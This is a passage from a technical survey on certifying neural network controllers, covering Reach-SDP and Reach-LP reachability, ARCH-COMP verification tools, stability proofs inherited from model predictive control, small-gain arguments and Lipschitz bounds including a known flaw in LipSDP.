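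They tested the constraints on 100 randomly generated networks for each of 27 combinations of size and depth. Using only the global sector and $1-w^2\ge0$ made the output intervals between 38.7 and 94.8 per cent wider on average. The comparison omits the local sectors of the pendulum analysis and the slope links between neurons, so it doesn't show how much the fitted constraints would add to them.

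The gain takes more computation, with nine multipliers per neuron instead of two. For 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, the fitted constraints took 378 seconds and the generic ones 17.6. α-CROWN, a verifier that optimises linear bounds on the neurons, took 21.7 seconds on a different machine with a graphics processor, and its intervals were 24.8 per cent wider than those from the fitted constraints. With only 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were on average 7.9 per cent narrower. For a trained tanh controller with 27 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, the fitted constraints gave bounds only 1.2 per cent tighter than α-CROWN's.

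These tests bound a network's outputs rather than the states of a closed loop, but the same constraints can also be used to test whether a set is invariant, meaning that the state never leaves it. Khalife and colleagues fitted constraints to the saturation in a car's active suspension with a force limit of 100 N and found an invariant ellipsoid. Its projection onto the states has about 9 per cent of the volume obtained with a local sector. Proving convergence is harder because a fitted constraint that is strictly positive at the equilibrium must have a multiplier of zero in the decrease condition, for the same reason as the unshifted slope links.

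For ReLU, the method keeps the exact description of the activation and adds products between neurons, in blocks of at most ten. It replaces the copositivity condition with the usual sufficient one, that the matrix is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and an entrywise nonnegative one. The semidefinite part only adds a nonnegative term to a sum that must not be positive, so any improvement comes from the products. A neuron whose pre-activation can't change sign is linear or zero and needs no constraint.

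On the ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, the methods gave these average widths for the first output:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Exact description of each ReLU, no links | 182.2 |
| With products in blocks | 128.2 |
| With products and tighter bounds on each neuron | 93.1 |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 |

The products narrow the interval by 30 per cent but raise the average solver time per bound from 8.3 to 239 seconds. By comparison, α-CROWN needs 3.1 seconds for a whole network. When Khalife and colleagues passed their tighter neuron bounds to α-CROWN, its output intervals became about 33 per cent narrower.

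## A double integrator and a quadrotor: bounding the reachable states

To bound the states of a closed loop, the analysis combines bounds on the network's outputs with a model of the plant and repeats the calculation at each time step. The resulting sets can be used to check behavior over a fixed time, such as whether a quadrotor will be in a given zone after one second without hitting a wall on the way.

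### Questions with a deadline

A finite-time reach-avoid question specifies a set $\mathcal X_0$ of starting states, a goal set $\mathcal G$, a number of steps $N$, and a set $\mathcal A_k$ of forbidden states for each step. If $\mathcal R_k$ is the reachable set after $k$ steps, the loop has the property when

$$\mathcal R_N\subseteq\mathcal G\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal R_k\cap\mathcal A_k=\emptyset\quad\text{for }k=0,\dots,N.$$

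This property neither implies stability nor follows from it. A stable loop can reach the goal too late or pass through a forbidden state first. Conversely, the trajectory from the first section that starts at 5.01 diverges, but it stays below 5.1 for twenty steps, reaching only about 5.07. The two kinds of proof can be combined by showing that $\mathcal R_N$ lies inside a certified region of attraction, in which case every trajectory meets the deadline and then converges.

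In practice, verification tools check these conditions on enclosures of the reachable sets. If the enclosures satisfy the conditions, so does the loop. If they don't, the loop may be unsafe or the enclosures may just be too large. The method in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) therefore returns only PROVEN or UNKNOWN.

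### One matrix inequality for one step

Reach-SDP, the method of Hu and colleagues, applies to a plant $x(k+1)=Ax(k)+Bu(k)+c$ whose matrices may change from step to step. It uses three quadratic expressions in the state $x$ and the neuron outputs $w$, one each for the current set of states, the network and a candidate for the next set.

Suppose the current set is a polytope given by the inequalities $H_ix\le h_i$. Every difference $h_i-H_ix$ is then nonnegative, and so are their products, which gives

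$$q_{\text{set}}=\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,(h_i-H_ix)(h_j-H_jx)\ge0,\qquad\gamma_{ij}\ge0.$$

For an ellipsoid $\|Cx+d\|\le1$, the expression is $\mu\,(1-\|Cx+d\|^2)$ with a single multiplier $\mu\ge0$. The second expression, $q_{\text{net}}$, is a weighted sum of the exact ReLU conditions and the slope links from the previous section. The third describes a half-space $a^\top y\le b$ that should contain every next state $y=Ax+Bu+c$:

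$$q_{\text{next}}=2\,(a^\top y-b).$$

The test requires $q_{\text{set}}+q_{\text{net}}+q_{\text{next}}\le0$ for all values of $x$ and $w$. In matrix form this is an LMI in the multipliers and $b$.

For any state in the current set and the outputs the network computes there, the first two expressions are nonnegative. The third therefore can't be positive, so $a^\top y\le b$ and the half-space contains every successor. The proof doesn't require an equilibrium or a Lyapunov function.

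The loop $x(k+1)=x(k)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x(k))$ with starting interval $[-1,2]$ is small enough to do by hand. Negative states stay where they are and positive ones halve, so the next states fill $[-1,1]$. For the upper limit, take $b=1$ and add a multiple of the ReLU condition $w\ge x$ and two products from the starting interval:

$$2(x-0.5w-1)+(w-x)+\tfrac13(2-x)(x+1)+\tfrac13(2-x)^2=0.$$

The sum is zero for every $x$ and $w$, so the test proves that no next state exceeds 1. No smaller limit holds, because the state 2 moves to exactly 1. For the lower limit, a similar sum equals $-\tfrac23(x+1)^2+w(x+1)-w^2$, which is never positive, so the enclosure is exact. With more neurons, the enclosure is usually larger than the true set.

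### Polytopes, ellipsoids and actuator limits

For a fixed direction $a$, the solver minimises $b$ to find the tightest half-space that the test can prove. A polytope with eight facets takes eight semidefinite programs per step, and the user has to choose the eight directions beforehand. An ellipsoid $\|Cy+d\|\le1$ takes only one program, which finds the centre, orientation and size together by minimising $-\log\det C$, and therefore the volume. This objective is convex, unlike the $\log\det P$ in the pendulum example, but the LMI needs rewriting with a Schur complement before a solver can handle it.

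In two dimensions, horizontal, vertical and diagonal facets often fit the true set well. The same pattern in six dimensions has 72 facets, 12 for the coordinates and 60 for the sums and differences of pairs, so Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids for larger systems. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) presents a method that chooses the facet directions automatically. On a double integrator, its sets were considerably tighter than fixed boxes, especially at later steps.

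Actuators have limits, and Reach-SDP includes them by adding two layers of ReLUs to the network. For a command $z$ with limits $\underline u$ and $\bar u$,

$$\mathrm{clip}(z)=\bar u-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\bar u-\underline u-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\underline u)\big).$$

With limits of ±1 and $z=1.7$, the inner ReLU returns 2.7, the outer one returns 0, and the command is 1. This formula represents the limits exactly, whereas the pendulum analysis replaced the torque limit with a sector. But the test relaxes the two new ReLUs like any others, which can loosen the enclosure.

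### The double integrator

A double integrator is an object whose acceleration is the command. With steps of one second its position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ obey

$$x_1^+=x_1+x_2+0.5u,\qquad x_2^+=x_2+u,\qquad |u|\le1.$$

Hu and colleagues designed a model predictive controller, which at every step plans ten steps ahead and applies only the first command. They then trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons on 2,420 pairs of states and commands from this controller. The reachability proof applies to the trained network itself, regardless of how well it imitates the predictive controller.

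The position starts between 2.5 and 3 and the velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. After six steps, both must lie between −0.25 and 0.25. Until then, the position must stay within ±5 and the velocity within ±1. Computing enclosures with eight facets for six steps takes 48 semidefinite programs, each with a 20 by 20 matrix for the 2 states, 15 neurons, 2 clipping ReLUs and the constant. The enclosures satisfy all the requirements, so the network does too. In the plot, the enclosures follow the exact sets closely, but Hu and colleagues don't report the enclosures' areas or the solver times.

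The proof covers the state only at whole seconds. If the object starts with velocity −0.5 and the command is 1 for one second, its position at the end of the second is the same as at the start, but halfway through it is 0.125 lower. To rule out a collision between samples, an engineer would have to enlarge the forbidden set to account for such deviations or use a tool that encloses the continuous motion.

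### The quadrotor

The quadrotor model has six states, three positions $p$ and three velocities $v$. The original inputs are the pitch angle $\theta$, the roll angle $\phi$ and the thrust $\tau$:

$$\dot p=v,\qquad\dot v_x=g\tan\theta,\qquad\dot v_y=-g\tan\phi,\qquad\dot v_z=\tau-g.$$

The only nonlinear terms are the two tangents, so choosing $u=(\tan\theta,\tan\phi,\tau)$ as the input makes the model linear without approximation. The 20-degree tilt limits become limits of ±0.364 on the first two inputs, which the clipping layers can enforce.

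The simplified model assumes that the quadrotor reaches any commanded tilt instantly and that its sideways acceleration doesn't depend on the thrust. On a real quadrotor, this acceleration is about $\tau\tan\theta$, which equals $g\tan\theta$ only while the thrust balances gravity. Using $\tau\tan\theta$ as an input would again give a linear model, but the limit on that input would vary with the thrust, and the clipping layers require fixed limits.

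The controller has two layers of 32 ReLUs and was trained on 4,531 samples from a nonlinear predictive controller. The starting ellipsoid is centred at position (4.7, 4.7, 3) with a velocity of 0.95 in the $x$ direction. It extends 0.05 in each position and 0.01 in each velocity. Reach-SDP computes ten ellipsoids, one for each time step of 0.1 seconds, and solves a semidefinite program with a 77 by 77 matrix for each. After one second the position must lie in the box $[3.7,4.1]\times[2.5,3.5]\times[1.2,2.6]$, and the $x$ position $p_x$ must never exceed 5. Since the quadrotor starts near $p_x = 4.7$ and is moving towards this limit, it has to brake before it can move back to the box.

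Hu and colleagues report that the enclosures verify these requirements, but they also list a speed limit of 1 in each direction, which no controller could meet. To reach the goal, $p_y$ must fall from at least 4.65 to at most 3.5 in one second, which takes an average speed of at least 1.15. Their plots show only positions, so the result probably covers the goal and the limit on $p_x$ but not the speed limits.

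### How overestimates compound

Reach-SDP uses the enclosure from one step as the starting set for the next. The enclosure contains states the loop can't reach, and the next step has to enclose their successors too.

This can inflate the sets enormously even when the analysis describes the controller exactly. Take the double integrator with the linear controller $u=-0.4x_1-x_2$:

$$x_1^+=0.8x_1+0.5x_2,\qquad x_2^+=-0.4x_1.$$

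The loop is stable, and in the long run its states shrink by 55 per cent per step. For states starting in the box $|x_1|\le0.25$, $|x_2|\le0.1$, the smallest box enclosing the next states has half-widths $0.8\times0.25+0.5\times0.1=0.25$ and $0.4\times0.25=0.1$, the same as the starting box. If each step starts from the previous box, the boxes never shrink. After six steps, the true set fits in a box with half-widths of about 0.0012 and 0.0027, so the computed box has almost 8,000 times the necessary area.

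The box bound is loose because a box doesn't match the shape of the true set. After one step the true set is a tilted parallelogram, and two corners of the box around it lie outside the set. The largest $x_1$ computed for the next step comes from one of these corners, which combines a position and a velocity that never occur together. Ellipsoids avoid this problem in this example because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. With a neural controller, the image of an ellipsoid generally has some other shape, so an ellipsoid drawn around it also includes unreachable states.

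Bounding the network and the plant separately makes the growth worse. In the same loop, the command ranges over $[-0.2,0.2]$. If any command in this range is allowed at any state, the half-widths after one step are 0.45 and 0.3 rather than 0.25 and 0.1, because the analysis pairs states that are moving away with commands that push them farther.

### Linear programs and partitions

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) introduces Reach-LP, a faster alternative to Reach-SDP. It uses CROWN to bound the command above and below by linear functions of the state, valid on the current set. For each facet direction $a$, it substitutes whichever bound pushes the next state further in that direction. The next state's position along $a$ is then bounded above by a linear function $g^\top x+n$, which a linear program maximises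 over the current set. Because the bounds on the command still depend on the state, the analysis does not pair every state with every command.

If the current set is a box with centre $m$ and half-widths $\epsilon$, no linear program is needed, since the maximum is

$$g^\top m+|g|^\top\epsilon+n.$$

A longer paper on the same tool, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), uses this formula.

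Reach-LP's sets are looser than Reach-SDP's, but it runs faster, and the time saved can go into partitioning. Reach-LP splits the starting set into cells, encloses the reachable states from each cell separately, and takes the union. In the linear example, splitting the starting box into 4 by 4 cells lowers the excess after six steps from a factor of almost 8,000 to about 540, measured on the smallest box around the union. The boxes for each cell still never shrink, but each starts with one-sixteenth of the area. With a neural controller, partitioning also helps because linear bounds on the network are tighter on smaller cells.

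Both papers measured the methods on the double integrator. The error is the area of the enclosure divided by that of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1:

| Method | Time, first paper (s) | Error, first paper | Time, longer paper (s) | Error, longer paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 | 19.35 | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
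| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 | 19.87 | 0.263 | 34 |

Everett and colleagues report sets ten times tighter than Reach-SDP's in half the time, which matches the first two columns, with an error of 19.87 against 206 and a time of 9.87 seconds against 20.31. (A figure caption in the same paper swaps the two factors.) But this compares partitioned Reach-LP with unpartitioned Reach-SDP. With the same 16 cells, Reach-SDP is as tight as Reach-LP in the first paper and almost three times tighter in the second. The tenfold gain in tightness therefore comes from partitioning, which the linear programs make fast enough to be practical.

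The speed difference matters more in practice. In the longer paper, Reach-LP needs about 0.016 seconds per cell, so it could process about 40,000 cells in the time Reach-SDP takes for 16. The gap grows with network depth. For a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP without partitioning took less than 0.75 seconds.

The comparison also puts Reach-SDP at a disadvantage, because Everett and colleagues ran it with rectangles instead of the eight facets that Hu and colleagues used. Everett and colleagues also used a smaller network, with two layers of five neurons. The error of 206 is so large partly because the true set is tiny by the last steps. In a five-step test with the same goal box as before, every method except unpartitioned Reach-LP proved the property.

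The longer paper also includes two methods that analyse the network and the plant separately, with errors of 70,218 and 654,556.

Reach-LP can account for bounded noise by adding the worst-case noise to $n$. For the six-state quadrotor with sensor and process noise, Everett and colleagues computed boxes for twelve steps in 4.89 seconds.

Uniform partitions require much more computation as the number of state variables grows, because four intervals per axis give 16 cells in two dimensions but 4,096 in six. The longer paper therefore also describes a partitioner that repeatedly halves the cell whose enclosure extends furthest beyond the simulated states. It uses the simulations only to choose which cell to halve, so the result is still a proof.

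### Several steps at once

Another remedy is to analyse several steps together, so that no intermediate enclosure replaces the true set. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic reachability, and calls the step-by-step approach concrete reachability. In the linear example, multiplying out six steps before drawing a box gives the tight half-widths of 0.0012 and 0.0027.

Analyzing several steps jointly requires a copy of the neural controller for each step. For the quadrotor, applying Reach-SDP to ten steps at once would involve one 707 by 707 matrix instead of ten 77 by 77 matrices. *Polyhedral Enclosures* names scalability as the main obstacle.

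*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computed backward sets, which contain the states from which the controller leads into a given target. If the target is an obstacle, a starting set that doesn't overlap its backward set is safe. Imposing the constraints of several steps together, along with some partitioning, lowered the final error from 21.96 to 2.74 and raised the run time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward sets to help reachability analysis scale.

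A tool can also work step by step with a set representation that records how the states depend on the initial state. A polynomial zonotope writes each state as a polynomial in shared factors between −1 and 1. In the linear example, the start is $x_1=0.25\alpha_1$, $x_2=0.1\alpha_2$. After six steps both coordinates are still weighted sums of the same $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, so the representation preserves which positions and velocities occur together and loses no information. For a nonlinear function, the tool substitutes a polynomial and adds an interval that bounds the error. These intervals accumulate, and limiting the number of terms loses further information.

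### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools on loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four entrants: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are truncated Taylor series with an error interval, and splits the starting set where necessary. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. immrax propagates intervals and polytopes. Unlike Reach-SDP, these tools handle nonlinear plants in continuous time and enclose the states without semidefinite programs.

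The twelve benchmarks are the same as in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). These are some of the 2026 results, with times in seconds for properties that the tool verified:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not verified | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | not verified |
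| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor with 12 states | 33 | 3,466 | not verified |

This quadrotor is much harder to verify than the one in the Reach-SDP example. Its model includes the angles and their rates of change, and its controller has three layers of 64 neurons. The starting box allows errors of ±0.4 in each position and velocity, and the altitude must settle in a narrow band within five seconds, or 50 control steps. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting box into 1,024 cells, while CORA proved the property without splitting. JuliaReach could prove it only from a box one hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

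Long horizons are still a problem. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can compound over 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to verify it, after the starting box was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension. No tool fully verified the spacecraft-docking benchmark. CORA's enclosures grew uncontrollably, although its simulations looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

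Some differences between tools' results come from the model rather than the method. For a single pendulum, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, while immrax found a trajectory that violates it. Both results are correct because they apply to different models. The benchmark holds each command constant for 0.05 seconds, while immrax assumes that the network responds continuously.

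The results barely changed between 2025 and 2026, except that JuliaReach ran faster. The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

Taylor models limit how large a set a tool can handle. A Taylor series converges only up to the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane, even if the function is smooth for all real inputs. The series for tanh at zero converges only for $|x|<\pi/2\approx1.57$, so adding terms doesn't help on wider intervals. Xie and Alanwar replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval instead of around one point. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$, whose Taylor series at zero converges only for $|x|<0.2$, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. The change makes no difference for polynomial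 plants, but it changed the result from UNKNOWN to PROVEN on some closed loops with sigmoid or rational terms.

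## A network in place of a predictive controller: Lipschitz bounds, small gain and incremental stability

The double integrator's network imitated a model predictive controller, but the reachability proof did not use this fact. A predictive controller usually has its own stability proof, which can extend to a network that copies the controller closely enough. The copying error has to be small, and near the equilibrium it also has to change slowly with the state.

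### Inheriting a stability proof

At every step, a model predictive controller minimises a cost such as

$$\tfrac12x_T^\top Px_T+\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\tfrac12\big(x_i^\top Qx_i+u_i^\top Ru_i\big)$$

over the next $T$ commands, subject to the plant model and to limits on states and commands. With standard weights, the minimal cost $V(x)$ falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function.

On a fast plant, there may not be enough time to solve the predictive controller's optimization problem at each step. If the plant and the constraints are linear, an engineer can solve it in advance for all states. The solution divides the state space into polyhedral regions, each with its own affine control law, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of states and constraints. A ReLU network is also piecewise affine, and it takes little computation to evaluate.

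Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, write the network's command as the predictive controller's command plus an error $e(x)$:

$$x^+=Ax+Bu_{\text{MPC}}(x)+B\,e(x).$$

Suppose the predictive controller alone shrinks $V$ by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step. An error of size at most $\bar e$ can raise the next value of $V$ by at most $L_Vs\,\bar e$, where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$ and $s$ accounts for $B$ and the choice of norm. Let $V\le c$ be the largest level set inside the state limits. The first test is

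$$\bar e<\zeta=\frac{(\rho-\gamma)\,c}{s\,L_V}$$

for some $\rho$ between $\gamma$ and 1. If it holds, no trajectory leaves this level set, and every trajectory ends up in a smaller one around the origin. A larger $\rho$ tolerates larger errors but guarantees slower convergence.

This test can't show that the state reaches the origin, however small the error. Suppose the predictive controller gives $x^+=0.5x$, and the network's error is $e(x)=x$ for $|x|\le0.01$ and stays at ±0.01 beyond. Near zero the loop is $x^+=1.5x$, so the state moves away from the origin and settles at ±0.02.

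The second test therefore limits the Lipschitz constant of $e$ near the origin, where no limits are active and the predictive controller is a linear gain $K$. If $\|(A+BK)^k\|\le\varsigma\lambda^k$ for all $k$, the test is

$$\text{Lip}(e)<\vartheta=\frac{-\lambda\ln\lambda}{s'\varsigma},$$

where $s'$ is another scaling factor for $B$ and the norm. When both tests hold and the smaller level set lies where the linear gain applies, every trajectory from $V\le c$ converges exponentially to the origin.

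The formula for $\vartheta$ is stricter than necessary. For $x^+=0.5x+e(x)$ it gives 0.347, although any Lipschitz constant below 0.5 is enough. The difference arises because the last step of the proof replaces $1+z$ with the larger $e^z$. Without that step, the limit is $(1-\lambda)/(s'\varsigma)$, which is 0.5 here.

The proof also requires $e(0)=0$. A trained network with biases rarely outputs exactly zero at the origin, but subtracting the constant $e(0)$ from its output fixes this and at most doubles $\bar e$.

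### Computing the two numbers

Sampling the error only gives a lower bound on its maximum. Fabiani and Goulart compute both numbers exactly with mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. One binary variable per ReLU indicates whether the neuron is on, and one per constraint of the predictive controller's optimization problem indicates whether that constraint is active. Once these variables are fixed, both controllers are affine in the state.

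Maximising the size of $e$ then gives $\bar e$ and the state where it occurs, which the engineer can add to the training data. The Lipschitz constant of $e$ is the largest norm, over all regions, of the difference between the two controllers' slopes. The program finds the predictive controller's slope in each region by shifting the state one unit along each axis, with the same constraints active, and taking the differences between the commands.

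Fabiani and Goulart tried this on chains of two to four masses, joined to each other and to walls by springs and dampers, with commands limited to ±1. The networks had 41 to 73 neurons, including the output neurons.

| Case | Regions of the exact law | $\bar e$ | Limit $\zeta$ | Lip(e) | Limit $\vartheta$ | Time for both programs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2,235 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 22 |
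| b | 9,161 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 225 |
| c | over an hour | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1,457 |
| d | over an hour | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 868 |
| e | over an hour | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 1,119 |
| f | over an hour | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3,497 |

All six networks pass the first test. Only cases c and f fail the second, yet in simulation their average cost is only about 0.001 per cent above the predictive controller's.

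The first test is very easy to pass here. Since the commands stay within ±1, a network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1 and would pass in cases a and b. That result is correct, because the dampers bring the masses to rest without any control, but it means we can learn little from these examples about unstable plants. Fabiani and Goulart also estimated $c$ and $L_V$ numerically, so $\zeta$ isn't a proven limit. It is at least 3.5 times the worst errors, which leaves some room for error in those estimates.

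*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) approximates controllers for uncertain linear plants with ReLU networks. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) allows an approximation error proportional to the size of the state, so the error must vanish at the origin. In the scalar loop, $|e(x)|\le0.4|x|$ is enough for convergence to zero, without a separate test of the slope. The paper also gives explicit bounds on the depth and width a ReLU network needs to meet a prescribed error.

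For nonlinear plants the predictive control law is generally not piecewise affine, so the mixed-integer programs don't apply. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the network's Lipschitz continuity to guarantee an error bound. A Lipschitz constant can extend a check at finitely many states to all of them. For example, if the error is at most 0.01 at every grid point and has a Lipschitz constant of 5, and every state is within 0.001 of a grid point, then the error is at most 0.015 everywhere. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (November 2026) still lists closed-loop stability as an open question for such networks, and derives conditions for practical stability, meaning convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

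### The small-gain theorem

The second test is close to the small-gain theorem, which goes back to work by George Zames in the 1960s. Under that theorem, a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains (the largest ratios of output norm to input norm) is below 1.

Take $x^+=0.5x+\pi(x)$, where $\pi(0)=0$ and $\pi$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. The plant $x^+=0.5x+u$ has a gain of 2, since a constant command of 1 drives the state to 2 and no other signal does better. Over any number of steps,

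$$\|x\|\le1.16\,|x(0)|+2\|u\|,\qquad\|u\|\le L\|x\|,$$

where the first term on the right covers the plant's response to its starting state. If $L<0.5$, the two inequalities combine to

$$\|x\|\le\frac{1.16\,|x(0)|}{1-2L}.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the squares of the state have a finite sum and the state converges to zero.

The limit on $L$ can't be raised, because $\pi(x)=0.5x$ turns the loop into $x^+=x$. But that controller pushes the state away from zero, and a Lipschitz constant doesn't distinguish it from one that pushes the state back. Suppose the engineer knows that the slope of $\pi$ lies in $[-1.4,0]$. The Lipschitz constant may then be as large as 1.4, almost three times the limit, but the slope of the loop lies in $[-0.9,0.5]$, so the state shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step.

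Recentring lets the small-gain theorem certify this controller too. It splits $\pi(x)$ into $-0.7x+r(x)$, where the slope of $r$ lies in $[-0.7,0.7]$, and counts $-0.7x$ as part of the plant. The plant becomes $x^+=-0.2x+r$ with a gain of 1.25, so the loop gain is $1.25\times0.7=0.875$, which is below 1. Recentring also lets the theorem handle unstable plants, which have no finite gain by themselves. Fabiani and Goulart's second test also recentres, with the gain $K$ as the centre and the network's error as the remainder. With several states and commands, separate bounds on the partial derivatives preserve more of the sign information than one Lipschitz constant does.

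### Bounding a Lipschitz constant

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) lists the stability of loops with learned controllers as one use for tight Lipschitz bounds. The simplest bound is the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values, because each matrix can magnify a distance by at most its largest singular value and an activation function with slopes in $[0,1]$ can't magnify it at all.

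The product can be far too large. Take the network

$$u=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5,$$

which looks much like a cosine for $x$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. The steepest slope is actually about 0.93. The product ignores that the two neurons enter the output with opposite signs.

The LipSDP program of Fazlyab and colleagues keeps this information. Let $\Delta$ denote the difference between a quantity's values at two inputs. For slopes in $[0,1]$, every neuron satisfies $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\ge0$. LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which some multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ give

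$$\|\Delta u\|^2-\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\le0$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$. The bound on the Lipschitz constant is then $\sqrt\rho$. In the example, $\Delta v_1=\Delta v_2=\Delta x$ and $\Delta u=\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2$. With $\rho=1$ and both multipliers equal to 2, the left side is exactly

$$-(\Delta x-\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2.$$

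This proves a bound of 1, half the product of the norms. A smaller bound can't be proved from slope bounds alone, because they allow one neuron to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0.

With one multiplier per neuron, the program took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. This brings back some of the looseness of the norm product. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP and its faster variants as much less scalable than norm products.

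A controller that operates in a limited region needs a Lipschitz constant only for that region. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) bounds each pre-activation over the region and uses the narrower slope interval that results. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the global Lipschitz bound was 14.4, while the bound for changes of up to 0.059 per pixel was 6.75. With the local bound, the certified tolerance per pixel roughly doubled.

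### The error in LipSDP

The most accurate version of LipSDP had extra multipliers that linked pairs of neurons through

$$(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big((\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)-(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big)\ge0.$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that this inequality can be false. Their example is the cosine-like network, where $\Delta v_1=\Delta v_2$. The inequality then becomes $-(\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2\ge0$, which forces $\Delta u=0$. LipSDP would therefore wrongly certify an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant for a function whose slope reaches 0.93.

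Their second counterexample uses two ReLUs, whose pre-activations change from −1.5 and 0 to 0 and 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1. With $\Delta v=(1.5,1)$ and $\Delta w=(0,1)$, the left side is $-1\times(0.5+1)=-1.5$. In the scaling that Pauli and colleagues use, this is −3, but they print −2. Either value contradicts the lemma because both are negative.

The original proof has the mistake described earlier for neurons with different equilibrium values, because it applies a result that requires identical shifted activation functions. The versions with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer remain valid because they don't link neurons in this way.

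The error was easy to miss because the flawed version seemed to perform well. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its bounds nearly matched a simple lower bound, the norm of the product of all weight matrices. In the cosine-like network, this product and the flawed bound are both zero. For ReLU networks, however, the norm isn't a valid lower bound. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still cites the original lemma for the set of multipliers.

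Pauli and colleagues also train networks under a chosen Lipschitz bound. For fixed multipliers and activations whose minimum slope is zero, the LipSDP condition can be made linear in the weights. Training alternates between fitting the data and solving a semidefinite program that adjusts a copy of the weights to meet the bound. The guarantee holds for the copied weights, so those are the ones to deploy. Solving a semidefinite program in every round limits the size of the network.

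### Incremental stability

Lipschitz bounds compare the network's outputs at any two inputs. The stability they prove can likewise compare any two trajectories. A loop is incrementally stable if all its trajectories converge to one another when they receive the same external inputs. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use a strong form of this, contraction, which requires

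$$|x^a(k)-x^b(k)|\le K\alpha^k\,|x^a(0)-x^b(0)|$$

for some $K>0$ and $\alpha<1$, and for every pair of starting states and every input sequence.

Stability of one equilibrium is weaker, even when it is global. Let $x^+=g(x)$ with

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}0&x\le1\\2(x-1)&1\le x\le1.6\\0.75x&x\ge1.6.\end{cases}$$

Since $|g(x)|\le0.75|x|$ everywhere, every trajectory converges to zero. With a constant disturbance of 0.5, such as a steady wind, the loop has equilibria at 0.5, 1.5 and 2. States that start below 1.5 settle at 0.5, and those that start above it settle at 2. No stability proof for the undisturbed equilibrium can rule out this dependence on the starting state.

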